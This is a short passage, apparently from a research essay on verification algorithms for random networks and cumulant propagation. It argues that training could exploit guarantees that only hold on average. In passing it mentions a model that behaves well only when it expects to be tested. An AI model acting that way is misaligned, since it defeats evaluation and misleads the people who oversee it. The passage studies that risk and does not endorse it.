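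The existing algorithms for random networks lack this protection because their guarantees are averages over random weights. The small student network that researchers trained with cumulant propagation may already have shown a mild version of the problem, but its only task was to imitate another network. Training would have much more to exploit in a model that behaved well only when it expected a test.
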